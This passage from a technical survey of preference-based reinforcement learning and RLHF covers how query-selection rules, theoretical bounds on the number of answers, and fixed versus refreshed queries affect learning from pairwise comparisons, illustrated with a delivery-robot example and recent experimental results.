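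Three of the rules come from research on *duelling bandits*, the problem of finding the best option through pairwise comparisons. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) makes two random draws from the learner's beliefs and takes the best reply under each. MaxMinLCB picks the reply with the highest worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the reply against which that chance is lowest.

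Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that look for a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the best reply under one random draw and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic chance of a clear win,

$$\arg\max_{j \neq k}\ \sigma\big(\bar r_j - \underline{r}_k\big)$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the top of the plausible range for the score of reply j, $\underline{r}_k$ is the bottom of the range for reply k, and σ is the logistic function.

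The table shows how much each rule improved on the starting model. The DPO column is an average over four tests, on which the starting model scored 0.506. The last column is the score on a benchmark for reward models, where the starting point was 0.290. The team treats differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and below 0.02 in the last column as noise.

| How the learner picked the pair | Replies judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
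|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Best of four against one of the rest | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best of 30 against worst of 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

All three bandit rules did worse than random choice for DPO. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good replies, as designed, but then paired them with each other, and DPO learned little from those comparisons. The two rules that chose pairs with large gaps did far better. DPO produced a better model with 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

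This seems to contradict the calculation at the start of the section, since the answer to a very unequal pair is easy to predict and carries little information. But DPO uses the pair itself as a training example, making the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely even when the verdict was predictable. For the last row of the table, the team used no judge and assumed that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters writes better replies than one with 0.6 billion. This gave the best DPO result. In this experiment, the contrast between the replies mattered more for DPO than the judge's verdicts did.

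Contrast alone is not enough to train a good reward model. The Qwen pairs produced by far the worst one, probably because they all came from the same two sources. Random choice did well, and InfoMax improved on it by only 0.019, which is just within the noise. DeltaUCB was the best rule for reward modeling and close to the best for DPO.

The large DPO gains also varied by test. DeltaUCB led random choice by 0.20 on general helpfulness and 0.08 on truthfulness, but by only 0.02 on school mathematics and not at all on following precise instructions. When the team replaced DPO with IPO or a similar method called SimPO, random pairs did much better, provided there were enough of them, and the Qwen pairs did much worse. A selection rule that suits one training method may therefore be a poor choice for another.

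These savings apply only to judging, because all 30 models still have to reply to every prompt. For a laboratory with an AI judge, generating those replies could cost more than the judgments it avoids. The approach makes more sense when specialists do the judging. They should also agree more easily on pairs with a large gap in quality, but Melikidze and colleagues didn't test their rules with people.

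## How many answers are needed in theory

Even the best query selection rule can't get more than one bit from an answer that is either A or B. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty for a bump, c, is one of 1,000 equally likely values. Each answer can at best halve the list, so the learner needs about 10 answers to find the right value. If the office manager gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about 19. With N candidates and an error rate of p, the minimum is about

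$$n \ge \frac{\log_2 N}{1 - h(p)}$$

where h is the entropy of a two-way answer, as before. If the reward has d unknown weights with ten possible values each, there are $10^d$ candidates, so the learner needs at least 3.3 error-free answers per weight.

Real tasks need many more answers, partly because the error rate isn't constant. As the learner narrows its search, the clips it must tell apart get closer in value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two clips differ in return by 0.1, the manager picks the better one only 52.5% of the time, and the answer carries at most 0.0018 bits of information. The information shrinks with the square of the difference, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many answers. This is why most of the bounds below contain 1/ε², where ε is the shortfall in return that the designer will accept.

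The learner can also ask only about behaviour it can produce. A question can halve the list of candidates only if the robot has clips with the right mix of metres and bumps, and it may have to explore the building for hours to get them.

### Regret, queries and environment steps

*Regret* adds up what the learner loses while it learns. If round t compares a run of policy $\pi_t$ with a run of policy $\pi'_t$, the regret after T rounds is

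$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V^* - \frac{V(\pi_t) + V(\pi'_t)}{2} \right)$$

where V(π) is the expected return of π under the true reward and V\* is the highest possible. *Query complexity* is the number of answers the learner needs before it can, with high probability, name a policy within ε of V\*. Regret matters if the robot is already delivering parcels while it learns. If it practises in a simulator, where bad runs do no harm, query complexity is the better measure.

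A bound on regret also bounds the number of queries needed to find a good policy. If the regret is at most C√T, the average shortfall per round is at most C/√T, so a policy drawn at random from the rounds is within ε of the best on average once T reaches C²/ε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, that takes 10,000 rounds. A bound on queries doesn't bound regret, because a learner can run bad policies to get informative clips and still finish with a good policy.

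Expert answers and environment steps need to be counted separately. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026), each episode runs two policies for H steps each and ends with one comparison. With H = 100, a thousand episodes therefore take 200,000 environment steps but only 1,000 expert answers.

### Duelling bandits

Much of the theory comes from research on duelling bandits, where the learner sees only which of two options won, not a score for each. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes duelling bandits as preference-based reinforcement learning with single-step episodes. In a duelling bandit problem, for example, a manager might compare ten fixed delivery routes, two at a time.

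Longer tasks are harder because they have many more possible trajectories. Four actions over ten steps already give more than a million action sequences. The learner also can't choose a trajectory directly, since it has to find a policy that produces it. Theorists therefore assume some structure, most often that the return is a weighted sum of d known features, so that an answer about one trajectory is evidence about others.

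Research on duelling bandits also offers a way to handle preferences that form a cycle, like those between the parcel-delivery policies X, Y and Z earlier. A *von Neumann winner* is a policy, possibly a random mixture of policies, that beats or ties with every other policy on average. In the parcel example, it picks X, Y or Z with equal probability. Wang and colleagues find such a policy by having two copies of the learner compete, rewarding each when the expert prefers its trajectory.

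### The first guarantees for longer tasks

Two algorithms from 2020 extended the guarantees to tasks with many steps. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) summarises both. The algorithm from Novoseller's group has a regret guarantee that holds only in the long run. Xu's group bounded the amount of data needed for a near-optimal policy, but assumed that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C at least as reliably as in either of those comparisons. Both algorithms work only when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

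Pacchiano and colleagues followed in 2021 with a regret bound that grows as κd√T. The factor κ describes how uninformative an answer can be in the worst case. It is one divided by the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, and if no two trajectories differ in return by more than R,

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$$

This is about 22 if R is 3, 150 if R is 5, and 22,000 if R is 10.

### Reducing the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning

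These early methods each needed their own algorithm and proof. Wang and colleagues showed that a learner can instead run a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and put a small program, P2R, between it and the expert. P2R works as follows:

1. It runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, $\tau_0$, as a fixed reference.
2. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory τ, P2R looks at all the reward functions that still fit the answers.
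3. If they nearly agree on the difference in return between τ and $\tau_0$, P2R returns that difference without a query.
4. If they disagree, the expert compares τ with $\tau_0$ many times. P2R converts the share of votes into a difference in return and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs as many environment samples as it would with a real reward, if it tolerates small errors in the rewards. The number of queries depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long the algorithm must train.

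A simplified version of the proof shows where the query bound comes from. With m votes, the share that favours τ typically differs from the true probability by at most 1/(2√m). P2R converts this share into a difference in return by inverting the Bradley–Terry curve, which multiplies the error by at most κ. Estimating the difference to within $\varepsilon_0$ therefore takes on the order of $\kappa^2/\varepsilon_0^2$ votes.

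If the return has d unknown weights, votes on about d sufficiently different trajectories are enough, because the features of any other trajectory are a combination of theirs. For more general reward functions, the *eluder dimension* replaces d. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which no trajectory's return can be determined from the returns of the earlier ones.

The errors from these d trajectories add up, so each needs d times as many votes, and the total is on the order of $d^2\kappa^2/\varepsilon_0^2$. Small errors in the reward of each step also add up over an episode, so with H steps $\varepsilon_0$ has to be about ε/H. If the expert compares single state–action pairs, and each of the S states and A actions has its own unknown reward, then d is SA and the bounds are

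$$\text{episodes} \approx \frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{queries} \approx \frac{\kappa^2 H^2 S^2 A^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithms.

The query bound can be larger than the episode bound. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it is at least 320 times as large, because κ is never below 4. The reduction is most useful when the reward is much simpler than the environment, as in a large building where the reward depends only on distance and collisions.

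Wang and colleagues also modified one reinforcement-learning algorithm directly instead of putting P2R in front of it. The query bound then grew linearly rather than cubically with the reward's dimension, but it also depended on how hard the environment is to learn.

They also prove that the learner needs some information about the expert's errors. If it doesn't know how differences in return affect the probabilities of the expert's answers, it may be unable to identify the best policy, even if there are only two possible curves for this relationship. The same can happen if the expert never errs, as in the earlier example of a safe and a risky action.

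### Exploring first and asking afterwards

P2R may need the expert at any moment during training. Zhan and colleagues avoid this with a *reward-agnostic* design, which collects all the trajectories before anyone answers a question:

1. The learner explores and builds a model of how the environment responds to actions.
2. It uses the model to choose pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered.
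3. It runs each pair once and sends all the resulting comparisons to the experts.
4. It fits a reward function to the answers and finds the best policy for it.

For the delivery robot, one pair of trajectories might contrast a long distance with a short one, and the next many bumps with few. Several experts can answer in parallel, and the same trajectories can be reused later to learn another person's preferences.

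Zhan and colleagues compare their bounds with those for the 2021 algorithm. Both methods need on the order of $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs of trajectories. The older method needs an answer for every pair, whereas theirs needs only $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ answers. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 features and R = 3, the older method's bound on answers is about 800 times theirs.

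That comparison leaves out the length of the task. In the full theorem, the number of answers grows with the fifth power of the episode length H, so doubling the length makes the bound 32 times as large, even if κ stays the same. The design also fixes every question in advance, so it uses answers on policies that an early reply might have ruled out.

### Exponential growth with the reward range

If every step can earn a point, the largest possible difference in return grows with the length of the episode, and κ grows exponentially with that difference. For example, to measure the difference in return between two clips to within 0.5, the learner needs about 16 answers if the true difference is near 0, 600 if it is 5, and 88,000 if it is 10. At a difference of 10, the expert picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the learner can't judge the size of the difference until it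 has seen a few of these mistakes. These figures take into account that lopsided votes vary less than even ones, which reduces the κ² in the simple proof to κ.

Asking about single actions can reduce the bound. In Zhan and colleagues' second algorithm, the expert compares two actions in the same state by how well the best policy would do after each. The bound then grows exponentially with the largest loss in return that one wrong action can cause, which is often far less than the full range of returns. If a wrong action never loses more than 3 points, κ is 22 even when an episode's return can reach 100. But the expert has to foresee where each action leads.

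In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep ordinary comparisons but change which reply the others are compared against. Suppose a language model's original reply has a reward of 0, a good reply 8 and an excellent one 10. Against the original, the good reply loses once in about 3,000 comparisons and the excellent one once in about 22,000, so the learner needs thousands of answers to tell them apart. When the good and excellent replies are compared directly, the excellent one wins 88% of the time.

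Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps raising the standard. In each stage, the model in training writes one reply to a prompt, and a fixed opponent writes the other. The training rewards a high predicted win rate against that opponent. When the stage ends, its result becomes the next opponent. Beating a weak opponent reliably requires a lead of at least some fixed amount of reward, so after about R stages the opponent is close to the best possible and the comparisons are informative. The number of answers is then on the order of

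$$\frac{d R^7 \log |\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions.

Researchers had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable, so this is a theoretical advance. However, $R^7$ is smaller than $e^R$ only once $R$ exceeds about 21. At that range, the worse reply would win about once in a billion comparisons. The proof covers only single-step tasks and assumes that the probability of a preference is a linear function of known features.

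In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, with a reward model as the expert, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on new prompts after three rounds, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for ordinary DPO with refreshed queries. A separate test supports the reasoning about opponents. When both replies came from the current model, the trained model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when one reply always came from the starting model.

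Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some earlier methods really do waste exponentially many answers. Suppose that one route is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. An optimistic learner tries options that might turn out to be better than they look, so it favours the two poor routes as long as it is unsure how they compare with the good one. But it compares the two poor routes with each other, which leaves that question open. With a probability of at least 16%, its policy remains at least 0.5 short of the best for

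$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\,r_{\max}/\lambda}$$

rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and λ = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Li and Yan instead compare a reply from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure uncertainty relative to the current policy. Their regret grows as $T^{(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+2)}$, with no exponential factor. This is close to √T when the penalty λ is small, but it is $T^{2/3}$ when λ is 1. They conjecture that removing the exponential factor unavoidably makes the rate slower. Their result covers only a fixed list of options without prompts, and it limits losses during learning, whereas the guarantee for SE-POPO applies to the final policy.

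A large reward range may matter mainly at the start. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives a bandit bound in which κ appears only in a term that becomes negligible as T grows. The main √T term depends on the slope of the preference curve near the best options, where comparisons are close and answers are most informative about differences in reward.

### Randomised exploration and experimental design

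Many of these guarantees depend on calculations that nobody knows how to do efficiently. The algorithms of Pacchiano's group and some of their successors search all policies for the most promising one, and Zhan and colleagues' method searches all pairs of policies for the most promising pair. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that this kind of search is intractable even when the states fit in a table.

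They replace the search with a random draw. In each round, the learner fits the reward weights to the answers and draws new weights from a normal distribution around the fit, with more spread in directions that the answers leave uncertain. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then finds a policy for the drawn weights, and the expert compares one of its runs with a run of the previous policy. The draw overrates some promising behaviour often enough to ensure exploration. The resulting regret is on the order of

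$$\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$$

Wu and Sun's earlier randomised method was the first that was efficient to run on tasks with linear structure, but its bound has $d^3$ outside the square root, which makes it about 32 times as large with ten features. A variant that only explores finds a near-optimal policy with $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries.

A second version reduces the demands on the expert. The learner gathers pairs of trajectories without asking about them until they contain a set amount of new information, and then picks which pairs to send. It picks them by *D-optimal design*, which maximises the determinant of

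$$V = \lambda_0 I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where $x_i$ is the difference in features between the two trajectories of pair i, I is the identity matrix and $\lambda_0$ is a small constant, set to 1 here for simplicity. Suppose the first pair contrasts 4 metres and one bump with 2 metres and none, so x is (2, 1) and the determinant is 6. Asking about the same pair again raises it to 11. Asking about a pair with x = (1, −2), such as 5 metres without a bump against 4 metres with two, raises it to 36. The rule looks only at the features, so unlike information gain it ignores how predictable the answer is. Any manager who dislikes bumps would prefer the 5-metre clip.

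The selection stops early once the chosen questions are as informative, by this measure, as asking about every pair once. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with T, and the expert can answer the questions within each batch in parallel. But Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in the worst case, a regret of order √T still requires a number of queries proportional to T.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a program as the expert. Both did about as well as training on the true reward, and the version with D-optimal design reached the highest performance with far fewer queries than the basic one. The method therefore works on an easy task, but the experiment didn't measure how much work it would save a human expert on a hard one.

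### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Pavlovic and colleagues replace the fixed list of features with a *kernel*, a measure of how similar two situations are, and assume that the reward and the environment vary smoothly with it. They add random noise to the learner's estimates to make it explore. Their algorithm is the first for this setting whose average regret provably falls to zero, and it runs in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of episodes, K. The regret is on the order of

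$$K^{\,1 - \frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}}, \qquad b = \frac{2\nu}{d} + 1$$

where ν measures smoothness and d is now the number of dimensions that describe a state and action.

The guarantee is weak unless the functions are very smooth or there are few dimensions. With ν = 2.5 and five dimensions, b is 2 and the regret grows as $K^{0.92}$. Halving the bound on the average shortfall then takes about 4,000 times as many answers, compared with four times as many for a √T bound. The result proves that learning is possible without hand-chosen features, but doesn't give a useful estimate of how many answers are needed.

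### Which algorithms can run

| Method | Answers for a near-optimal policy | Can it run? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, trajectory comparisons | κ²d³/ε² | Efficiently for small tables with state–action comparisons |
| Zhan and colleagues | κ²d²/ε² | No efficient way to choose the policy pairs |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | κd³/ε² | Yes, with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm |
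| Chen and colleagues | dR⁷ log\|𝓡\|/ε² | Yes, in a simplified form, for language models |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms of the other quantities and the length of the task, and d doesn't mean quite the same thing in each row.

For language models, the simplest loop also has guarantees. Its learner is *greedy*, meaning that it uses a KL penalty but no exploration bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the learner's regret, measured with the penalty included, grows only with the logarithm of T when the eluder dimension is bounded. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the dependence on the eluder dimension. The learner still explores because the penalty stops it from abandoning any reply that the reference model might write. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that, under additional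 conditions, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts.

These results depend on a strong penalty. The 2026 bound contains the factor $e^{2\eta}$, where η is 1/λ. This factor is about 7 when λ is 1 and about $10^{43}$ when λ is 0.02, a value that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT. The theory therefore doesn't explain why greedy training works with the weak penalties that laboratories use.

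Practical versions also often depart from the theorems. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the model a bonus for replies unlike those in past comparisons. In theory, the size of the bonus includes the exponential factor, but in their experiments they base the size on the typical uncertainty of past comparisons.

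### What the bounds leave out

The bounds show how the number of answers grows, but they are poor estimates of the number itself. With two features, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, κd³/ε² is about 18,000 and κ²d²/ε² is about 200,000, ignoring constant factors. In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study, people taught a simulated car to steer sensibly with about 70 answers. Worst-case bounds must hold for even the hardest environment and reward function, and most tasks are easier.

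The bounds also count each comparison as one query, whether it involves two hour-long runs or two one-second clips. Most assume that a Bradley–Terry model with a known curve describes the expert, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the expert compares total returns. If people instead judge a clip by the situation it leads to, more answers will make the fitted model more precise without correcting this error.

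Most of the theory also assumes a single, consistent expert. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows several experts whose answers deviate from the true preference, as long as their total deviation stays within a budget. Its upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with the number of episodes, the number of experts and the budget, so a better algorithm couldn't remove the regret caused by the experts' deviations. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, models how competent each rater is, uses the raters' stored comparisons to guide later exploration, and bounds the expected shortfall of the final policy.

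## Query-only and query-plus-RL methods compared

Worst-case bounds don't tell a designer whether to run reinforcement learning at all, or whether to go back to the expert once training has begun. Researchers often fold these into one choice between "offline" and "online" training, but the two decisions are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on a reward model |
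|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries | DPO on stored pairs of replies | A reward model fitted once and then optimised, roughly as for InstructGPT |
| Refreshed queries | PPL on clips from the current policy | PEBBLE |

The word "online" is also confusing. It can mean that the expert keeps judging new behaviour, or only that the policy keeps producing new behaviour for a reward model to score, with all the expert's answers collected before training. The learner gets new information about what the expert wants from the expert's new answers, but not from the reward model's new scores.

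### Fixed queries, with and without reinforcement learning

If the expert's answers are fixed, it isn't obvious that a reward model should help, because the learner has the same information with or without one. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, repeat a point from earlier work that fitting a reward model can only lose information.

Results on simulated robot arms are mixed. Besides PPL and CPL, Cho and colleagues tested P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the stored comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning on the stored clips. Averaged over their 24 combinations of task and dataset, PPL succeeded 66% of the time, P-IQL 60% and CPL 44%. P-IQL beat CPL in 23 combinations and beat PPL in ten. PPL used about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL, but the simulated expert suited PPL.

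How researchers prepare the clips can matter more than which method they use. On bin-picking, CPL succeeded at most 27% of the time with the clips that Cho's team generated, but 76% and 69% of the time with two sets from CPL's developers. With the developers' clips, CPL also did about as well as PPL across all six tasks.

P-IQL trained only on stored clips, so it made little use of a reward model's ability to score new behaviour. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the value of that ability on language models. They gave two learners the same labelled pairs of replies. One learner trained directly on the pairs with the IPO loss. For the other, they fitted a preference model to the pairs, had the policy write new replies, and applied the same loss to those replies as labelled by the preference model.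 An 11-billion-parameter model, rather than people, labelled the original pairs and evaluated the final policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

The learner that wrote new replies did better on all four datasets, with a larger lead on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and open-ended chat. Tang and colleagues call this learner "online" and the other "offline", but both depended on the same fixed set of answers to pairwise comparisons. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of writing new replies, not of asking for new comparisons.

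Tang and colleagues then tested whether fresh replies helped only because they were more varied. If so, a policy trained on a stored copy of them should do just as well. They saved every pair from the successful run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them. It did little better than the policy trained on the original pairs, except on the chat dataset, where it nearly caught up with the successful run. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did no harm. The pairs seem to help most when they come from roughly the policy that is training on them.

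Higher-quality replies didn't close the gap either. When the fully trained policy wrote both replies in each pair, a new learner improved only slightly on its starting point. It did better when the starting model wrote at least one of the replies. Without such a reply, a large difference in quality within the pair didn't make up for its absence. This seems to conflict with ActiveUltraFeedback, where pairs with a large difference in quality helped DPO greatly. The choice of loss may explain part of the disagreement, because random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback did much better with IPO, the loss that Tang's team used.

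Tang and colleagues also found that ranking replies well and writing them well are different skills. Policies trained on the stored pairs ranked 60–70% of those pairs correctly, while policies trained on fresh replies ranked slightly less than 50% correctly but wrote better replies. Rising accuracy on stored pairs is therefore poor evidence that a model's writing has improved. The gap between the learners narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters. These models were small and dated even in 2024, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

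### Asking only at the start

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the value of fresh answers by asking all the questions at the beginning of training. They used the same number of answers as in their test of query selection, again supplied by a program. The agents did poorly. As the policy changed, its behaviour moved away from that in the early clips, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

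In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept the ball in play in extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of moves. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence about losing and little about winning. A delivery robot whose first clips showed many bumps and no deliveries might likewise learn to avoid bumps by standing still.

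This is close to the worst case for fixed queries, because an untrained agent's play gives the expert almost no information about good play. A language model starts with readable replies, so a batch of comparisons collected at the start should remain useful for longer.

### Training policies between questions

Running reinforcement learning between questions can also help the learner decide what to ask. Lindner and colleagues measured this benefit in their corridor experiment by varying how often IDRL retrained its candidate policies over the course of 20 clip ratings. The final policies fell short of the best one by these amounts:

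| Updates of the candidate policies | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 12 |
| None (random queries) | 11.8 | 15 |

With a single update, the learner trained its candidates before the first rating and never revised them, but it still did better than random choice. Four updates gave the swimming robot nearly the full benefit and the four-legged robot about three quarters of it. Cutting the updates from 20 to one reduced the running time from about 40 hours to 20 for the swimming robot and to 10 for the four-legged one. The simpler methods took two or three hours.

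All the clips came from one fixed exploration policy, so the updates changed which clips the learner selected for queries but not which clips were available. In an ordinary loop, a better policy would also produce better clips, so the experiment probably understates the benefit of updating.

### Ten times fewer answers for a language model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger saving. Their team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in four ways, using up to 200,000 prompts with one comparison each:

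- **Offline.** The starting model writes all the replies. The team fits a reward model to the answers and then optimises the policy.
- **Periodic.** After every 25,600 answers, the team trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the answers so far, beginning again from the starting model. The new policy writes the next batch of replies.
- **Online.** After every 64 answers, the team adjusts the existing reward model and policy slightly instead of training new ones.
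- **Information-directed.** Training works as in the online version, but the learner also chooses what to ask. It writes 16 replies to each prompt and picks a pair by ensemble disagreement, using 100 small networks attached to the reward model.

Information-directed training with fewer than 20,000 answers matched offline training with 200,000. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training, so part of the gain comes from using fresh replies and the rest from how pairs are chosen. Asghari and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind reported two- to fivefold reductions in the number of answers needed, on a narrower range of prompts.

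**The collapse.** Earlier online methods improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the update. For each reply y and its rival y′, the policy receives the signal

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where P is the reward model's prediction. A positive signal makes the reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model gives y a 60% chance of winning. Without ε, the signals for the two replies are +0.1 and −0.1. If ε were 0.02, they would be +0.12 and −0.08, so the update would push up slightly harder than it pushes down. One plausible reason why this helps is that lowering a reply's probability moves that probability to other text, some of which nobody has judged. The team could also avoid the collapse by lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model,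 but both gave worse results.

The team also tried updating the policy directly from the rater's new answers, without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than online training with a reward model. One advantage of the reward model is that, for every pair the rater judges, the online method can train the policy on up to three more pairs that only the reward model has scored.

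In these experiments, the questions were answered by a reward model instead of people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements, and its answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The same reward model scored the final policies, so a policy could also raise its score by learning the reward model's quirks. The tenfold saving is a strong result for this simulated rater, but people could be harder to learn from.

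Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million answers with their method would match a billion with offline training, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of answers and a and b are constants, and extended both curves. A billion answers is 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment used, so a slight error in the curve's shape could change the predicted gain enormously.

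### Refreshed queries without a reward model

A query-only method can also keep collecting comparisons of new behaviour. For language models, this usually means repeating DPO on new pairs from the current model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which collecting new pairs in every round gave much better results than DPO on a fixed set. It also describes a study in which training on replies refreshed only occasionally could outperform training on entirely fresh ones, provided the team updated the reference model often enough. That study covered only tasks whose answers a program can't check.

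The drawback is that someone has to keep judging pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the current model writes one batch of new pairs before training starts or resumes, which the developers mix with older data. This needs only one more session of judging and provides replies close to what the model already writes, the kind that worked best for Tang's team.

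Cho and colleagues compared PPL with refreshed queries to PEBBLE on five robot-arm tasks, giving both methods the same number of answers on each task. PPL collected new clips every 1,000 steps and compared a clip from its latest policy with one from a recent earlier policy. It reached success rates comparable to PEBBLE's, although it skipped PEBBLE's initial exploration phase. It used 8.8% as many parameters as PEBBLE because it had neither a reward model nor a network for estimating values.

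PPL and PEBBLE probably learned from different experts. PPL's expert answered queries using the labelling procedure from CPL, while PEBBLE used the B-Pref code, whose simulated experts ignore what could happen after a clip ends. Some of PPL's success may therefore be due to its expert.

These results conflict with those of Asghari's team, whose reward-free methods performed worse. The tasks, models and training methods differ too much to tell why. A failed attempt to make a method competitive is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because another team might tune the method better. Still, the robot results show that a reward model isn't always necessary when the queries are fresh.

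### What theory can explain

One explanation for the weakness of fixed data is *coverage*, meaning how well the stored replies represent those the policy might write. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of finding the best policy, while reinforcement learning on fresh replies needs only partial coverage. Roughly, DPO can raise the probability of strange replies absent from the stored pairs, whereas sampling replies from the policy exposes them to the KL penalty. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, trains on stored comparisons but measures the KL penalty on fresh replies, and it did better than purely offline training.

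Coverage can't be the whole story, since Tang's shuffled copy covered the same replies as the successful run and still did worse. Shi and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the reward model and the policy may be unable to represent the right answer. They consider unlimited data and perfect training, and ask what happens if one of the networks is too limited:

| | The reward model can represent the true reward | It can't |
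|---|---|---|
| The policy can represent the best behaviour | Both approaches find the best policy | DPO does at least as well |
| It can't | Reinforcement learning on the reward model does at least as well | Either can win |

Suppose the delivery robot must use one speed everywhere, although the ideal speed differs between corridors and the lobby. A learner with an accurate reward function can work out which compromise earns the highest return. A learner that fits its policy directly to the expert's answers chooses the speed that best predicts them, which may be different. Shi and colleagues prove that fresh pairs don't always remove this disadvantage, even when the sampling method is designed to bring DPO closer to the true objective. But if the reward and policy networks are both too limited, in matching ways, DPO with fresh pairs can beat both DPO on fixed data and reinforcement learning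 on a reward model.

A simple reward function can also be easier to learn than the policy that follows from it. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n answers, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward learner that looks for a few relevant features can reduce its error to about

$$\frac{k \log d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features, of which five matter, the second figure is about 29 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, finding the best small set of features is computationally hard. A more practical estimator has an error of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which in this example is smaller than $d/n$ only with fewer than about 29,000 answers. The result shows that a reward model can reduce the number of answers needed, but it covers only one specially built task.

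Hu and colleagues accept that studies often favour fresh replies but argue that methods for fixed data are still worth developing. They attribute some of DPO's faults to its loss function. Their EXPO losses, which use neither a reward model nor fresh replies, achieved higher win rates than DPO-type methods on real preference data. An experiment that compares DPO with reinforcement learning may therefore show a weakness of DPO's loss rather than of fixed queries.

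Fresh queries can also be uninformative if they compare a new option with one that is too weak. Li and Yan give an example in which a learner compares each new reply with one from a poor, fixed reference model, and learning can stall for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

### What the answers and the training cost

The choice also depends on prices. Suppose a loop needs 1,000 answers and ten training runs, while a one-pass method needs 5,000 answers and one run, and they produce equally good policies. If a training run costs \$20 and an answer costs a, the totals are

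$$\text{loop} = 1{,}000\,a + 200, \qquad \text{one pass} = 5{,}000\,a + 20$$

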